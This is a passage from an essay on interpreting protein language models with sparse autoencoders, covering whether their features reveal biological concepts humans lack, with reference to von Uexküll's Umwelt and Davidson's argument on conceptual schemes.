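| Simon and Zou | ESM-2, 8 million parameters | Matches a Swiss-Prot concept | 25% in the best layer, under 20% across layers |
| *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* | ESM-2, 3 billion | Matches a Swiss-Prot concept | At most 13% |
| *RumiFold* | RumiFold, after training on protein function | Matches one of about 9,300 Swiss-Prot labels | 13.7% |
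| *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* | ESM-2, 8 million, layer 4 | Any statistically significant link | 93.5% |
| Hu and colleagues | ESMC, 6 billion | Has a written description | 100% |

The share depends mostly on what counts as an explanation, because a statistically significant link can be very weak. Local shape scored below 0.3 for 82 per cent of the layer-4 features it was significantly linked to, on a scale where chance is about 0.01 and perfect prediction is 1.

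The 100 per cent figure for ESMC has a different weakness. Biohub explains that its pipeline maps features onto known biology from protein databases, so it will describe even an unfamiliar feature in familiar terms. Some descriptions in the published list, *ESMC SAE Features*, are precise. Feature 7, for instance, marks every seventh position along coiled coils, in which long helices wind around each other. Feature 9 is less clear-cut, responding to certain positions in collagen, to helices that cross cell membranes and to stretches rich in proline or glycine. A list of examples can't show whether the autoencoder mixed unrelated signals or these regions share a property that biologists have no name for.

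A better test is whether a description predicts the feature's behaviour on new proteins. Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe about 1,200 features and then use the descriptions to predict how strongly other proteins would activate each feature. The median correlation with the true activations was 0.72, which is good, but the test covered only each protein's highest activation, so a description could score well without identifying which amino acids activate the feature.

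Human categories don't always fit the features well either. Hu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to sort enzymes into seven broad classes using ESMC's features, leaving out one subclass at a time. It put 47.7 per cent of the left-out enzymes in the right class, compared with 14.3 per cent expected by chance. It did best on hydrolases, at 68 per cent, and worst on isomerases, at 23 per cent. Hu and colleagues suggest that isomerases scored low because chemists define them by the overall change to a molecule, which enzymes can bring about with very different machinery. ESMC was probably trained on many of these sequences, so only the labels were new.

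### What the unmatched features turned out to be

When a model feature is active on a protein with no matching label, the label is sometimes missing from the database. One InterPLM feature marks a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. It was also highly active on a protein with no such label in Swiss-Prot, but another database, InterPro, lists the pattern in that protein. *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (Silberg, Simon and Zou, 2025) reports automatically finding at least 491 missing labels for the overall arrangement of a protein's fold. More gaps are likely, since the main catalogue of short functional motifs in complex organisms lists only about 350, according to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*.

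These are new facts, but they fit existing concepts. So do the evolutionary links that Biohub highlights between gene-editing enzymes in distant branches of life. The links may be new to the databases, but they are examples of common ancestry, one of biology's oldest concepts.

Features that divide a known category more finely come closer to being new concepts. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* describes four features that share one database label, for a domain found in histidine kinases, but are each active on a different part of it. Local shape could distinguish 78 per cent of the layer-4 features that shared a label. The network also appears to use such features. When the researchers removed them, its predictions of which amino acids touch shifted in the expected direction, and shifted more than when they removed comparison features. Structural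 biologists could learn these distinctions easily, because they can see the marked regions on a model of the protein.

Other apparent discoveries are artefacts. *Disentangling Protein Family Signals in Protein Language Models* compared six protein families in four models, then shuffled the amino acids within each sequence. The families often remained just as distinct, so the models may be responding to each family's proportions of amino acids rather than recognising the family itself.

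Lindsey, in *Phages, protein language models, and the art of not fooling yourself*, tested whether proteins that have unusual embeddings in a model are new to science. She used ESM-2 embeddings, without a sparse autoencoder, to examine about 600 unexplained proteins from viruses that infect bacteria. About 90 lay far from all proteins of known function, and many of these formed small clusters, as undiscovered families would. A sequence search found that 32 of the 600 had no known relatives, but only 7 of those were among the 90, compared with about 5 expected by chance. None of the 32 had a convincing new fold. Most of the 600 had near-identical relatives in the databases, although those relatives were usually unexplained too.

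It is unresolved whether these models have learned concepts that humans lack. Silberg and colleagues found that 615 of 10,240 features consistently mark similar structures in unlabelled proteins from environmental samples. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) treat features as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms when they help predict a protein's properties but have no known function. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* links features to known causes of heat resistance in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and to amino acids that nobody had associated with heat resistance.

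No study appears to have taken a model feature that matches no known biology and shown by experiment that it corresponds to a kind of pattern biologists had never described. Onkar Gujral, who led a similar study at MIT, told MIT News that people could learn new biology from opening up the models "when the models get a lot more powerful". The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that models have no concepts humans lack, because most labelling methods look for known biology and few laboratories have tested the unmatched features.

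Convergence could help researchers choose which features to test among those that match no known concept. A feature deserves more attention if it reappears both when they retrain the autoencoder and when they examine a second protein model with a different training task. Many may not reappear in the second model. *Structural Locality Differentiates Residue-Tokenised Bidirectional and Causal Protein Language Model Families* compares ESM-2 with RITA, which predicts each amino acid only from those before it. At every depth tested, ESM-2's features were more concentrated in one region of the folded protein. Biologists could test the features that do reappear by mutating the amino acids those features mark and measuring what changes.

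### Overlapping Umwelten

Systems can share a world but respond to different parts of it. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the term *Umwelt* for the world as an organism perceives and acts on it. A tick waiting on a branch responds to the smell of a mammal's skin, then to warmth, and to little else. A bat in the same wood relies on echoes. Their Umwelten may overlap very little, but both animals can detect the same deer or moth only because it is really there.

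Koepke and colleagues use this idea to interpret the partial agreement between image and text models. In their view, the models have overlapping Umwelten, sharing broad categories but arranging the contents of those categories differently. The researchers contrast this with Plato's single ideal and cite Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a lion even if it could talk.

This interpretation fits models of matter well. An interatomic potential takes in elements and positions and is trained to predict energies and forces, which doesn't require distinguishing a medicine from a poison. A general language model is trained on plenty of text about medicines and poisons but has no direct measure of the force on an atom. Both can still represent an OH group, because the group affects a molecule's energy as well as what chemists write about the molecule.

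If this is right, concepts that humans lack are most likely in the fine structure of models whose inputs differ most from human experience. People could still come to understand these concepts, because they have long used instruments to extend their Umwelt, the world as they can perceive it, and a sparse autoencoder is another such instrument. The measurements compare models only with each other, so they don't show how much any model's Umwelt overlaps with a biologist's.

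### Davidson on untranslatable schemes

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) that the idea of a wholly alien set of concepts makes no sense. He identified conceptual schemes with languages, so two people have different schemes only if neither can translate the other's language. A completely alien scheme would then be a language that is largely true but untranslatable. Davidson held that we cannot understand truth in a language apart from translation, because to say what makes a foreign sentence true, we have to state the condition in our own words.

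He also rejected the milder idea that a scheme could be partly alien. An interpreter who doesn't yet know what a speaker means or believes has to assume that the speaker is mostly right, a rule known as the principle of charity. The interpreter can identify particular disagreements only against that shared background. Even then, nothing settles whether the speaker has a different concept or the same concept and a different belief.

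Simon and Zou faced this choice when the Nudix feature was active on an unlabelled protein. They could have concluded that the feature tracks something other than the Nudix box. Because it matched the label everywhere else, they assumed instead that the database was missing a label, and InterPro supported this. Feature 9 of ESMC is harder to interpret. It is active on both collagen and membrane helices, which could be an error or a different concept, and it agrees too little with any one human label to decide which.

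Translation in Davidson's sense pairs sentences that are true under the same conditions, and it depends on what speakers believe. A mapping between embeddings doesn't meet this standard. The linear map between Orb-v3 and UMA pairs lists of numbers, which are neither true nor false. It preserves enough information to predict a crystal's properties, but as Landau and Keren argue, matching structure doesn't determine what either list represents. Someone could build a perfect map between two protein models whose concepts are alien to us without understanding either model. A tested description of a feature in human language comes closer to translation, because it is a claim about when the feature should be active, and that claim can be wrong.

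Davidson's argument is therefore less reassuring about AI than it may seem. It applies to speakers with beliefs, but a potential can use a distinction to predict energies without believing anything. At most, the argument counts against concepts that nobody could grasp, since concepts we could learn or describe from outside can be translated to some extent. Thomas Nagel disputed even that in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined people who never develop beyond the mental age of nine. They could have a language and a concept of truth but could not understand much of physics, and Nagel saw no reason to assume that adults are free of such limits.
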